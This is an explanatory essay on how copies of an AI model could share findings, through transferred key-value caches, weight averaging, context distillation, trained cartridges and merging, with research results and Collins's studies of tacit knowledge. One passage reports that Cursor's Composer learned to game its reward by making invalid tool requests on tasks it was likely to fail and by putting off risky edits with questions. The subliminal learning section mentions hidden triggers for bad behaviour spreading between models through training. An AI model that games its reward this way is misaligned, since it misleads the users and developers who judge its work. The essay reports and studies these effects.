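Higher accuracy with a transferred cache doesn't prove that the receiver used information from the sender. In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) tested this in LatentMAS by swapping the cache just before it reached the receiver.

In the first experiment, only the sender saw a list of four made-up facts, such as "invyqqz keeps signal word zevrlel". The receiver had to say which of the four names went with a given signal word. With the right cache, Qwen3-8B answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. With the cache of a sender whose list lacked the information needed to answer, it scored 23–25%, about chance. With a cache from a different question, it scored only about 11%, and in nearly two thirds of those cases it gave the other question's answer.

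The second experiment used standard tests that the receiver could attempt alone. On school mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B scored 93.68% with either the right cache or one from a different problem. In all seven combinations of Qwen3 model and test, Cheng and colleagues ruled out a difference of more than 2.8 points, the average gain that Zou and colleagues had claimed for the same kind of relay. On medical exam questions, the receiver benefited from a well-formed cache almost regardless of which question it came from. Replacing the cache with zeros lowered the score by 14.7 points, but replacing it with another question's cache lowered the score by only 0.4.

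In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) used a similar method and found a somewhat larger role for content on harder mathematics problems. The transferred message raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 15 points. A message from a different problem still raised it by 8.33 points, so the other 6.67 depended on having the right message. Cheng and colleagues note that this result comes from a single run.

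A receiver that has seen the source also needs less of the cache. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *See What I See, Know What I Think*, used Qwen3-4B as both sender and receiver. Its cache has 288 parts, one for each of 8 heads in 36 layers, and they kept a chosen number of parts and set the rest to zero. When the receiver could read the problem itself, it scored 88.3% on the school mathematics test with ten parts, against 91.7% with all 288. When it had only the cache, accuracy was still low with 150 parts and recovered only as they kept more.

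The ten parts may have added little, since a receiver that can read the problem can often solve it alone. But the second result shows that trimming a cache is risky without knowing what the receiver already has. An instance that had opened the same log file could manage with a fragment of the successful instance's cache, while one that had never seen the file would need much more of the cache.

### Can identical copies misunderstand each other?

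These experiments partly test Patel's prediction that exchanging internal representations will nearly eliminate miscommunication. In the experiment with private facts, full cache transfer was almost perfect for three sizes of Qwen3 and for Microsoft's phi-4. But the same models did about as well when Cheng and colleagues put the facts into the receiver's prompt as text, so for short, definite facts there was almost no misunderstanding left for the cache to remove.

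A fifth model, Mistral-Nemo-12B, answered 84–86% of the questions from the cache and almost 100% from the text. The sender and receiver also had identical weights in this case, so identical weights don't guarantee a lossless transfer. Cheng and colleagues think the relay doesn't preserve the content well enough.

When the caches were swapped, a receiver that got the wrong list usually relied on it without noticing that it belonged to a different question. A receiver would presumably rely on a sender's honest mistake too. If the successful instance had blamed the wrong script, its cache would have passed on that belief. An error in a text message also misleads the receiver, but a person can at least read the message.

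*Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication* (2026) describes an attempt to make cache messages checkable. Changing one private fact in the sender's context moved the receiver's probability for the target answer by 13.8 percentage points. An automatic reader trained on such messages detected 93.1% of these substitutions, with false alarms on about 5% of unaltered messages. The facts were artificial and the reader was set up to expect certain kinds of fact, so the task was easier than reading the record of a day's research.

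The receivers in all these tests also had done little or no work of their own before the transfer. By evening, each of the hundred copies has its own history, and two of them may have reached opposite conclusions about the data file. A cache transfer would give the receiver the sender's side in full detail, but it wouldn't establish which conclusion is right.

### Copies trained apart

Cache transfer is simple between copies with identical weights because both use the same matrices to compute keys and queries. The receiver's queries can therefore match the sender's keys, and the receiver can use an entry as if it had read the token itself. The main adjustment is for position, since many models encode a token's place in the text in its key.

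If developers then train two copies separately, their matrices diverge, but lightly specialized copies can still share much of their caches. LoRA, a common method, keeps the original weights fixed and trains small extra matrices for each task. *LRAgent* (2026) split the caches of agents trained this way into a part from the original weights and a small part from the extra matrices. Sharing the first part lowered accuracy by at most 0.7% on average. For variants of one model with more general fine-tuning, *DroidSpeak* (2024) recomputes the cache for the layers where the differences matter most and reuses the rest.

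Separately trained models are much harder to connect, even when their caches have the same shape. Khare had two Qwen3 models of different sizes read the same science question, then replaced one model's cache with the other's.

| Sender → receiver | Receiver's accuracy with its own cache | With the sender's cache |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B → Qwen3-4B | 87.0% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3-4B → Qwen3-8B | 91.2% | 39.2% |
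| Qwen3-1.7B → Qwen3-0.6B | 52.7% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B → Qwen3-1.7B | 73.9% | 23.7% |

Guessing would give about 25%. The first pair did surprisingly well, but the same two models did badly in the other direction, so a matching shape is a poor guide to whether a transfer will work.

A common origin isn't always enough either. Marincat (2026), in *Portable Semantics, Private Dialects*, trained six small systems on top of the same frozen model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. In each system, four instances with shared weights learned to pass numbers from 0 to 16 to one another as vectors. Marincat then inserted one system's vectors into another. Two systems whose added parts had started from the same random values could decode each other's vectors perfectly, though they had seen their training data in different orders. A second such pair was only partly compatible. The transfer failed in all 26 combinations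 of systems with different starting values, even after Marincat fitted mathematical translations between their vectors. The task is tiny, however, and the vectors are not cache entries.

Patel's imagined firm would have this problem with its specialized workers. One solution is to train adapters that convert one model's cache entries into a form another can use, as Chen and colleagues did. In one test, two instances of Qwen3-8B read documents before anyone had asked a question, and an instance of Qwen3-4B later answered from their converted caches. It gave exactly the right answer to 56.0% of 7,241 questions, compared with 23.8% when it received the documents as text. The team had trained the adapter for this task, so the comparison doesn't show that caches are better than text in general. Each new pair of models also needs its own adapter.

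Another solution is to send words instead of vectors. In *Share the Symbol, Not the Vector*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave different models the same list of 221 English words. If the sender reads that object A is red and sweet, it sends the list numbers for "red" and "sweet". The receiver looks up its own vector for each word and adds it to its internal state, so neither model has to interpret the other's vectors.

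Li and colleagues asked the receiver four questions about a pair of objects, including two asked after the objects had swapped a property such as colour. Across 25 pairings of models, the receiver got all four right in 72.0–98.3% of cases. When the researchers linked each word to the vector of a different word, this fell to 4.4% or less. With the correct vectors, the two largest receivers did about as well as when they read the same words as ordinary text.

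## Writing one instance's findings into the weights of all copies

Text messages, shared files and transferred caches all put a finding into an instance's context. The finding about the restart script has to reach each of the other ninety-nine copies, survive compaction there, and reach every copy an operator starts later. Training could put the finding into the weights instead. Any copy that loaded the new weights would then have it without needing it in context, just as it already has the definition of a learning rate.

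In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton argues that identical copies of a model can each study different data and then pool what they learned by averaging the changes to their weights. He considers this a great advantage of digital systems over brains. What a brain has learned works only with its own wiring, so a student has to imitate what a teacher says and does. According to notes on one of Hinton's lectures, people exchange about 100 bits per sentence. In an interview excerpt, CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he estimates that copies with a trillion connections exchange something like a trillion bits when they average their weight changes.

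### Averaging in ordinary training

Developers already train large models this way, using a method called *data-parallel training*. For example, a model might have only two weights, w₁ and w₂, and output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ for inputs x₁ and x₂. Copies A and B both start with weights (0, 0). Copy A is trained on an example with inputs (1, 0) and correct answer 4, and copy B on one with inputs (0, 1) and correct answer 2. Both initially output 0.

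Each copy now computes a *gradient*, which gives the rate at which the error grows as each weight increases. If the error is half the squared difference between the model's answer and the correct one, the gradient is that difference times the inputs:

Copy A: (0 − 4) × (1, 0) = (−4, 0)

Copy B: (0 − 2) × (0, 1) = (0, −2)

Average: (−2, −1)

Both copies multiply the average by a learning rate, say 0.5, and subtract the result from their weights, which become (1, 0.5). Copy A's weights have now moved towards fitting an example that only copy B processed. If the copies keep repeating the step, both approach (4, 2), which fits both examples. A single copy trained on both examples together would have followed the same path.

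Most of the trillion bits in Hinton's comparison are not new information. The gradient for a one-line note about the restart script contains no more information than the note, and neither does the note's key-value cache. Averaging saves study time because ten thousand copies can each take a different course at once, and afterwards none of them has to read the other courses.

### Why running instances don't do this

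A training program compares the model's output with something, then runs a pass backwards through the layers to compute the gradient. The software that serves a model to users normally runs it only forwards, so when the successful instance found the fault, no program calculated how the weights should change.

Leaving the weights unchanged is also more efficient, because chips can serve many sessions together by multiplying all their vectors by the same weight matrix. At a panel held by CBMM, a research centre at MIT, Hinton said that "fast weights", which would change separately for each case, bring little benefit on present hardware because different cases could no longer share a matrix.

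Someone therefore has to turn the contexts into training material afterwards. The obvious way is to save the transcripts and fine-tune the model to predict their text. But Lampinen and colleagues found, using invented facts, that a model fine-tuned on a statement may be unable to infer its reverse. Training on a whole transcript also makes the model more likely to repeat the day's wrong guesses.

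Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025), in *Cartridges*, saw a similar weakness when they trained a small add-on to a model to predict the text of long financial documents. With the add-on, the model had memorized the documents almost perfectly but answered other kinds of questions about them badly.

### Distilling a context

*Context distillation* trains the model to behave as if it still had the context. It uses two versions of the model. The *teacher* has the context, such as a note that the restart script resets the learning rate, and the *student* doesn't. Both receive the same question, such as what to check after a run fails.

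Suppose the student gives "data file" a probability of 0.9 and "restart script" 0.1, while the teacher gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measured the cost of mismatched expectations earlier, is then

0.9 log₂(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.8) ≈ 1.65 bits

Training changes the student's weights to bring this number towards zero over many questions. In the older method, the teacher writes the answers and the student imitates them. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the student writes the answer instead. The teacher supplies its own probabilities at every token, so the student gets corrections for its own mistakes.

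The researchers tested this on mathematics problems and two small puzzle games, Frozen Lake and Sokoban, whose rules the model had to work out by playing. The model first wrote down general lessons from its own attempts. They then compared giving the model those lessons in its context with training them into its weights.

| Task and model | No lessons | Lessons in context | Older distillation | New distillation |
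|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 75.0% | 79.0% | 79.5% | 80.9% |
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B | 6.3% | 31.4% | 35.2% | 38.3% |
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | 9.4% | 48.4% | 51.6% | 53.9% |

On all three tasks, the trained models did better without the lessons than the original model did with them. But these results use the best of 300 sets of lessons, which the researchers chose by testing each set on extra problems. With randomly drawn sets, the new method scored 26.5% on Frozen Lake, and the score varied a good deal between sets.

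Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, turned the method into a repeating cycle in which the model plays, extracts lessons, trains on them and plays again with its new weights. Their most useful result for the hundred copies compares extracted lessons with raw transcripts, both put through the same distillation. In the first round of Sokoban, the model solved 7.5% of puzzles without any record of earlier games, 7.8% after training on raw transcripts and 21.4% after training on extracted lessons. A day's log apparently needs to be distilled into lessons before it is worth writing into the weights.

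The cycle also worked better when the lessons came from the same model. On Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B reached 31.1% after training on lessons from its own games and 22.7% after training on lessons from the larger Qwen3-4B. Dong and colleagues suggest that the smaller model couldn't carry out the larger model's strategies. If so, copies of a model have an advantage in teaching each other, though this is one comparison on a 3 × 3 grid.

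A single round of training used 1,280 or 6,400 sampled games, but the restart script produced one finding. To write that finding into the weights by this method, a developer would first have to generate many varied situations in which it matters.

The trained model may also give worse answers if it later reads the same lesson in its context. *When Context Returns* (2026) tested 14 combinations of models and tasks and found repeated cases in which restoring the original context turned correct answers into wrong ones. A copy that had learned about the script through training could therefore do worse after opening the shared file that describes it. In other cases the context still helped, which suggests that the model had learned only part of it in training.

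### A small add-on in place of new weights

Eyuboglu and colleagues train a short key-value cache, which they call a *cartridge*, and leave the model's weights unchanged. Instead of computing the cache directly from text, a training program adjusts its values until a model that loads it behaves as if it had read a much longer document. First, the model reads the document in pieces of 512 to 4,096 tokens and generates conversations with itself about each piece. Then the program trains the cache on those conversations by context distillation, with the model that can see the relevant piece as the teacher.

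Across tests with documents of 100,000 tokens or more, cartridges matched the accuracy of putting the full text in context while using 38.6 times less memory. A single cartridge also worked for a 484,000-token textbook on Kalamang, a language with few written sources, even though the model could attend to only 128,000 tokens at once.

Training a good cartridge took about 30 minutes on eight H100 chips for a Llama model with 8 billion weights. That is far more compute than reading the document once takes, so training is worthwhile only if many instances will need the same material, as a hundred copies working on one code base might. Sending a sentence about one script as a text message takes much less compute than training a cartridge.

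The team also tried storing documents in LoRA matrices, which alter what the model's weights do. As they made the matrices larger, accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 54.7% to 45.3%. With cartridges (trained caches) of similar size, it fell only to 54.3%. A cartridge can also be removed with no lasting effect on the model, but each copy must load it, and it takes up some of the memory for that copy's context.

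### Forgetting and merging

The loss of general knowledge in the LoRA test is a mild case of *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new training damages old abilities because the same weights serve many purposes. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) traces the problem to research from 1989.

In the two-weight model, training on a new example can spoil a correct answer to an old one. With weights (1, 1), the model gives the correct answer, 2, for inputs (1, 1). Suppose a new example has inputs (1, 0) and correct answer 3. Training on this example alone raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ at 1, because x₂ is 0. The model's answer to the old example is now 4. Weights of (3, −1) would have fitted both examples, but training didn't use the old example again, so nothing moved w₂ toward −1.

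One remedy for forgetting is to mix old examples into the new training. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* lists two others: limiting changes to weights that matter for earlier tasks and adding capacity for new skills. It also describes Google's Hope, a prototype whose parts update at different speeds. Gabe Goodhart of IBM said that Google's results do not resolve forgetting, though such a design may reduce it.

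The training method matters too. Over two rounds in Dong and colleagues' Frozen Lake experiment, the older form of distillation steadily reduced the model's ability to follow unrelated instructions, while the newer form barely changed it. A model that learned every day would go through hundreds of rounds, so even small losses could add up.

Companies could also let copies train separately for a long time and merge their weights at the end. In data-parallel training, by contrast, the copies have identical weights each time they compute their gradients. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b. One copy finishes training with weights of 4 and 1, and another with 1 and 4, so both correctly multiply the input by 4. Averaging their weights gives a network with weights of 2.5 and 2.5, which incorrectly multiplies the input by 6.25.

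Merging does less damage if the copies have changed different weights or stayed close to their common starting point. An alternative is to keep what each copy adds separate. Eyuboglu and colleagues trained a separate cartridge on each company's annual report, then loaded two at a time without further training. The model answered questions that required both reports better than it did with one cartridge, or with as much of the two reports as fit in its context.

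That avoids the conflict between weights, but every addition takes up room. Two cartridges are also easier to combine than the findings of a hundred copies, some of which may contradict each other.

### Subliminal learning

Training on a model's output can pass on more than the developer intended. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called *subliminal learning*. They told a teacher model to love a particular animal, such as owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. After removing everything except numbers, they fine-tuned a second instance of the original model on the lists, without the instruction about owls. When they asked this student for its favourite animal, it named owls much more often than it had before the fine-tuning.

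The effect was reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but in Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller open model, it appeared for only a few animals. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarizes other work in which capabilities and hidden triggers for bad behaviour passed between models in the same way. It also notes that the animal tests are limited, because a student that keeps saying "owl" may have picked up the concept without the preference.

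Cloud and colleagues attributed the effect to the shared starting weights. If the teacher is a slightly altered version of the student, training the student to produce the teacher's outputs tends to alter the student in the same direction, even on an unrelated task. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that the instruction to love an animal acts much like adding one fixed vector to the model's internal numbers. The student learned a closely aligned vector, and undoing the change in that direction removed more than half of the acquired preference.

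An instance that has spent a day on research is in a similar position to this teacher. It has the original weights, and its context shifts what it writes. Any copy trained on its reports could in principle pick up some of that shift, including a mistaken suspicion that the reports never mention. Editing the reports for content would not remove that suspicion.

How likely this is in practice depends on the training method. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect rose and then fell as they enlarged the LoRA matrices, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended heavily on the instructions before the question. In one setting, a student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when it had the same standard instructions as during training and in 12.9% without them, compared with 8.9% for the original model.

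Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find the effect when they trained all the weights of a model, though it had only 160 million. They also tested whether the teacher and student need a common origin, using versions of Pythia that differed in their starting weights, the order of their training data, or both. They counted the students whose preference rose above that of every comparison student trained on neutral numbers.

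| What teacher and student shared | Share of students above every comparison student | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of data only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer therefore doesn't strictly require a common origin, but it is far stronger with one. Part of the signal was that the biased teacher used some numbers more often than others. Random lists with the same frequencies produced 40–92% of the transfer in Pythia, but only 5–36% in OLMo, another family of models.

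*Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that ordinary-looking text can pass a favourable attitude, for example towards New York City, from one model to another, even when the models belong to different families. Ordinary text has more room for hints than a list of numbers, so the effect may come partly from hints that the filtering missed.

### How often deployed models learn from their work

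*Continual learning* means learning from experience after deployment. *Continual Learning Exam* applies the term to AI agents whether they change their weights, their stored notes or both. Deployed agents today mostly learn by changing their notes. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* describes current practice as large collections of text files that software inserts into an agent's context. It presents a model that updates its weights every night as a vision for the future.

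Some people in the industry expected faster progress. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026, and that Dario Amodei, its chief executive, thought the problem was easier than it seems. Dwarkesh Patel and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, saw it as a major obstacle.

At least one company has reported updating a deployed model's weights several times a day. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described how Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer on users' reactions. The company collects billions of tokens of interactions, turns users' responses into reward scores, and uses the scores to adjust all the weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if it has not become worse. The cycle takes about five hours.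 For its smaller Tab model, which suggests code as the user types, Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next training step.

In a test with real users, edits by the new version of Composer stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and it received 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. It also found ways to cheat. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to make such requests in tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a bad score. It later learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. Every user gets the same weights, so these habits would have reached all users if Cursor hadn't noticed them.

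This is close to continuous updating, but it doesn't pass on individual findings. Jackson and colleagues say that the reward signal is noisy and needs large batches of interactions to produce any progress. A user's rejection of an edit might teach Composer to write safer edits in general, but it would be unlikely to teach the model that one project's restart script resets the learning rate.

Even if the same cycle could write such a finding into the weights, it would be slow for a project whose instances work in parallel. Suppose the successful instance finds the fault at six in the evening and new weights arrive at eleven. The other ninety-nine copies will have worked a combined 495 hours without knowing this, when a text message could have told them in seconds. A five-hour delay matters much less over a project of several months, and training could be a good way to keep lessons that the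 copies will need repeatedly.

### Would faster updates remove the difference between weights and context?

If training could absorb each day's contexts overnight, most of what a copy needed to know about a project would be in its weights by the next morning. Patel argues for something like this in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, where he says AI companies are discarding their most valuable data. Dong and colleagues' results from the puzzle games give the idea some support. Adding lessons to the context stopped helping once the context was full, but a round of training raised performance further and made room for new lessons.

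Patel also describes an opposing view that better contexts would make such training unnecessary. New employees often need six months to become productive. If an instance could keep six months of work in its context and use all of it well, it could learn the job without changing its weights. Even then, a second instance would have to load those six months too, which would take considerable memory.

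*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues for keeping the weights fixed and storing experience outside them, because repeated fine-tuning is expensive, risks making the model forget what it learned earlier, and offers no reliable way to undo an error. A company can restore weights saved before the error, but it then loses everything else the model has learned since. If the experience is stored as notes in a file, the company can delete the wrong note and keep the rest.

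Notes can also remain useful after a model is replaced. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), agents with fixed weights stored notes from feedback on their work, and the notes still helped when the researchers gave them to a different model. A company that had trained the same lessons into the old model's weights would have to repeat that training on the new one.

The risk of spreading errors is a stronger objection to merging knowledge between copies than between people. A text message shows which instance made a claim, so another instance can check it. After training, a mistaken claim would be every copy's first guess, with no record of its source. Goodhart makes the related point that users trust a model partly because it works today as it did yesterday. Frequent merging would also make the copies' ideas more alike, which can be a loss when nobody yet knows which idea is right.

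Faster updates alone can't remove the difference either. If all copies are to keep the same weights, a new finding has to stay in one instance's context until the next shared update. If each instance instead changed its own weights as soon as it learned something, the copies would no longer be identical, and the other ninety-nine would still lack the finding.

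## The tacit knowledge of small teams: which parts copies would have

Copies can get a small team's unwritten know-how from their weights only if that know-how existed before the project, so it matters when human teams acquire theirs. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from the sociologist Harry Collins, who has spent much of his career watching physicists try to repeat each other's experiments.

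### A laser that nobody could build from papers

*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) follows the spread of a new kind of gas laser, the TEA laser. This laser needs an even electric discharge through the gas, but at high pressure a discharge usually collapses into a spark-like arc. A Canadian defence laboratory solved this in 1968 by using pulses too short for an arc to form, but kept the laser secret until announcing it in 1970. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed members of all seven, and later members of the five North American laboratories involved in bringing the technique to Britain.

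Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, including unpublished reports, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from one where the laser already worked, through visits, telephone calls or a transfer of staff. In four of the twelve links Collins traced, someone moved between laboratories for a long period. He also twice heard of people who had failed after learning from someone who knew all the details but had never built the laser.

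In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins described one thing that builders missed. The laser has a large, heavy capacitor, which releases its charge into the gas through an electrode. A circuit diagram doesn't show how long the lead between the capacitor and the electrode should be, so someone working from one would naturally stand the capacitor on the bench and run a long lead up to the electrode. People who had visited a successful laboratory built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. The length matters because the laser depends on short pulses, and a longer lead has more inductance, which resists changes in the current. In a simple circuit with inductance L and capacitance C, a pulse lasts about π√(LC), so four times the inductance makes the pulse twice as long.

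The laboratories that gave advice didn't always know which details mattered. One of them supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very exact. A laboratory that followed this advice found the electrodes impossible to make. But lasers worked at another British laboratory, which had filed the electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and at an American one, which had used lengths of aluminium banister rail.

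Some of the missing knowledge was secret rather than tacit. The university laboratories competed, and one scientist said to Collins that he had always told the truth, "but not the whole truth". Copies working for one operator would have less reason to withhold information. Collins says he chose a case likely to illustrate his point, so the study can't show how often written instructions fail.

### A year of failed measurements

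*Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes a later case that involved no such rivalry, in which physicists tried to measure how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating once set in motion. They express this as a quality factor, or Q, which is higher when the vibration dies away more slowly. For about 20 years, a group at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million. Until the summer of 1999, nobody elsewhere had got above about 50 million, and some Western physicists doubted the Russian results.

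In 1998, members of a group at Glasgow University spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high value. The group worked for three more weeks on a piece of sapphire that Checkhov had left behind, hanging it in 20 different ways, but never measured a value above 20 million. Checkhov then looked in his laboratory's notebooks and found that this piece was worse than he had said. The group kept trying anyway, because working beside him had convinced them that he was careful and honest. He returned in 1999, and after another week they measured a value of over 100 million.

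In this experiment, the crystal hangs in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber. Any energy that leaks into the thread, the clamp or the remaining air makes the sapphire seem worse than it is, so mistakes nearly always give low values. The Glasgow group had used steel piano wire, while Checkhov used fine silk with a little grease on it. A Russian book recommended pork fat but couldn't convey how much was enough. (Checkhov sometimes ran the thread behind his ear instead, which worked only for physicists with the right kind of skin.)

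The leader of the Glasgow group thought patience was the most important thing they had learned. They used to accept a value once several runs gave the same result. Checkhov would go on for days, changing the set-up by tiny amounts, because he knew from experience that the value could still rise.

Collins distinguishes five kinds of knowledge that people can pass on by working together:

- *Concealed knowledge*: experimenters keep a trick to themselves, or a journal has no room for it.
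- *Mismatched salience*: so many things could matter that the two sides attend to different ones. The expert doesn't think to mention something, and the learner doesn't think to ask.
- *Ostensive knowledge*: someone has to show it, because words and pictures can't convey it. The right amount of grease is an example.
- *Unrecognized knowledge*: an experimenter does something the right way without realizing that it matters, and a visitor picks up the habit.
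- *Uncognizable knowledge*: people can do something without knowing how, as when they form grammatical sentences in their own language.

Collins saw none of the last kind of knowledge pass between Moscow and Glasgow, because both groups already spoke the same broad language of science. Copies of a model would start with at least that much in common. Checkhov brought newer, more specific knowledge, and two groups of trained physicists still needed three week-long visits to transfer it. An Australian group briefly reported in July 1999 that it had repeated the Russian results independently, so visits may not be the only way to gain such knowledge.

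### Teams that work apart

Collins studied a handful of laboratories. Lin, Frey and Wu (2022, published in *Nature* in 2023) looked for a similar effect in 20 million papers and 4 million patents. Their study, *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, compared teams whose members all worked in one city with teams spread across several. Among papers by on-site teams, 28% had a disruption score above zero, compared with 22% when members worked more than 600 km apart. For patents, the figures were 67% and 55%. Most of the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for field, period, team size, individual authors and several other factors, leaving 20.4% against 19.5% for papers and 58.2% against 56.5% for patents.

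Their second analysis doesn't depend on citations, so it may be more useful given the doubts about the disruption score. It uses statements in four journals about what each author contributed, and follows 21,373 scientists who had published with both kinds of team.

| Activity | Scientists' chance of taking part, on-site team | Same scientists, remote team |
|---|---|---|
| Conceiving the research | 63% | 51% |
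| Writing the paper | 60% | 49% |
| Analysing data | 58% | 50% |
| Performing experiments | 42% | 43% |

Lin and colleagues attribute the fall in the first row to tacit knowledge. Early in a project, they argue, an idea is hard to put into words, so people need to be together to work on it. But they did not measure tacit knowledge, and the other rows fit this explanation less well. Writing a paper is one of the most explicit parts of research, yet participation in it fell almost as much.

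*Disrupting Science* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) suggests that distance may matter less than it once did. The study followed teams whose members had worked at one institution and later worked at different ones. Over six decades, the split made a team about 2 percentage points less likely to produce work in the most disruptive 10%, but the effect faded and turned positive in the 2010s. The researchers attribute this change to tools such as video calls and shared documents, and found that a split did less harm in countries with better broadband. Lin and colleagues, by contrast, found a disadvantage in every period.

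The two studies define both remote work and disruption differently, so it is hard to say which is right about recent years. If better tools did remove the disadvantage of remote work, then people can learn much of what they learn from each other in person remotely too, given good enough tools. That would be encouraging for AI instances, which can't meet in person.

### Knowing whom to ask

Members of a close team also know which colleague remembers what. Psychologists call this *transactive memory*. In *Group Versus Individual Training and Group Performance* (1995), Liang, Moreland and Argote taught people to assemble transistor radios, some in groups and others alone. A week later, everyone worked in groups of three, either with the people they had trained with or, if they had trained alone, in a new group.

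The groups that had trained together remembered more of the procedure and built better radios. The researchers analysed videotapes of the work and concluded that transactive memory was the main cause. Lewis and Herndon (2011) report that later studies, in laboratories and workplaces, have consistently linked transactive memory to better group performance. Radio assembly has known steps, so the experiment is a better guide to how groups carry out a procedure than to how they find a new one.

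The British laser builders had very little of this kind of knowledge. One defence laboratory, which Collins calls Grimbledon, helped most of the others. The other six laboratories made 15 possible pairs, and in eight of those pairs the two didn't know of each other's work on the laser. Collins estimates that the laboratory that struggled with its electrodes could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to another. Yet when he told the laboratories about each other, none got in touch, so knowing whom to ask helps only if people are willing to ask and answer.

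Wegner, Erber and Raymond compare transactive memory to a set of separate computers, each with a short directory of what is stored on the others. The comparison fits copies of a model well. When a hundred copies start work, they don't need a directory because they all have the same knowledge. By evening, one has read the restart script and another has tested the data file, but the weights don't record which copy did which. A shared file could serve as the directory. At 50 tokens per copy, the entries for the other ninety-nine would take up only 4,950 tokens, though each copy would have to keep its own entry up to date.

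### Where copies would have each part

The advantage of a close team can be divided into four parts, and copies would have them in different places.

| Part | Example from the laser | Where copies would have it |
|---|---|---|
| Craft skill | Knowing how capacitors, leads and discharges behave | In the weights, if training supplied it |
| Shared standards and vocabulary | Agreeing how many failed runs to allow before giving up | Mostly in the weights; terms coined during the project are in a context |
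| Knowledge of who knows what | Knowing which laboratory has electrodes that work | Nowhere at first; later, in any context or file that lists it |
| Unwritten history of the project | Remembering that the laser failed until someone moved the capacitor | In the context of the instance that did the work; nowhere if that context closes without a record |

People acquire craft skill and common standards largely by working side by side, which is easier for four people than for a thousand. Copies of a model have both as soon as an operator loads the weights, however many copies there are. A small team of copies would therefore have no advantage over a large one in craft skill or common standards.

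Instances learn who knows what, and the history of the project, during the work. They have more of this knowledge in common when they share a context or can read a full record, however many of them there are. Fifty instances that can all read one another's transcripts share more history than two that exchanged a one-line summary before their sessions ended.

Small groups would keep some of their advantage, because more instances produce a longer record. If each instance produces 100,000 tokens in a day, four produce 400,000, which some models could read in full. A thousand produce 100 million, so each instance would have to rely on summaries or searches, and the group would share an archive without every instance knowing what was in it.

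Shared standards can also do harm when they are wrong. The Glasgow physicists used to accept a value once several runs had agreed on it. A thousand copies with the same habit would all have stopped at the same low value, and their agreement would have made it look more reliable. Copies that direct laboratory work also depend on a technician or a robot for manual skills such as greasing a thread, and running another copy of the model doesn't provide another skilled technician.

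### When the craft is newer than the weights

The skill that matters at a research frontier is often new, so training can't have put it into the weights. This is a stronger objection to counting craft skill as something copies already have. Collins makes a similar point about the builders of the TEA laser, who would have learned little of the relevant tacit knowledge as apprentices because the field was new. The Glasgow physicists had years of general training and still failed for a year. On this view, copies could share everything a textbook teaches, and much that it doesn't, while lacking the skill needed to make a new experiment work.

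General skill did help the laser builders, since the number of visits a laboratory needed depended partly on how much relevant expertise it already had. A copy that understands electrical discharges well should likewise need less help than one that doesn't. But the objection is right about new craft. Like the history of the project, it begins in one instance's context and has to be passed on to the others. The argument about team size then depends on how much of this craft can be passed on.

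AI agents can leave a fuller record than people do, which is one reason for optimism. A physicist's notebook contains only what she chose to write down. An agent does most of its work by producing text, including reasoning, commands and code, and it gets most results back as text. Software can save all of this automatically.

Collins suggested that human experimenters report how many attempts a result had taken, so that others would know how long to persist. In his made-up example, a result first took 17 months and about 165 runs, and now takes about seven runs for each new sample. A log that keeps the failures contains such figures automatically, and the Glasgow group might have learned some of its patience from them.

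An operator can also start a new instance from the successful instance's complete transcript, which gives it almost everything the first one had read, tried and written. The nearest human equivalent is lending an experienced colleague, who can be in only one laboratory at a time, while an operator could start instances for fifty laboratories at once. The method works only if the full transcript still exists and fits into a context. A copy that starts from a summary is more like the person who had all the particulars but had never built the laser.

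### Turning local knowledge into something a firm can copy

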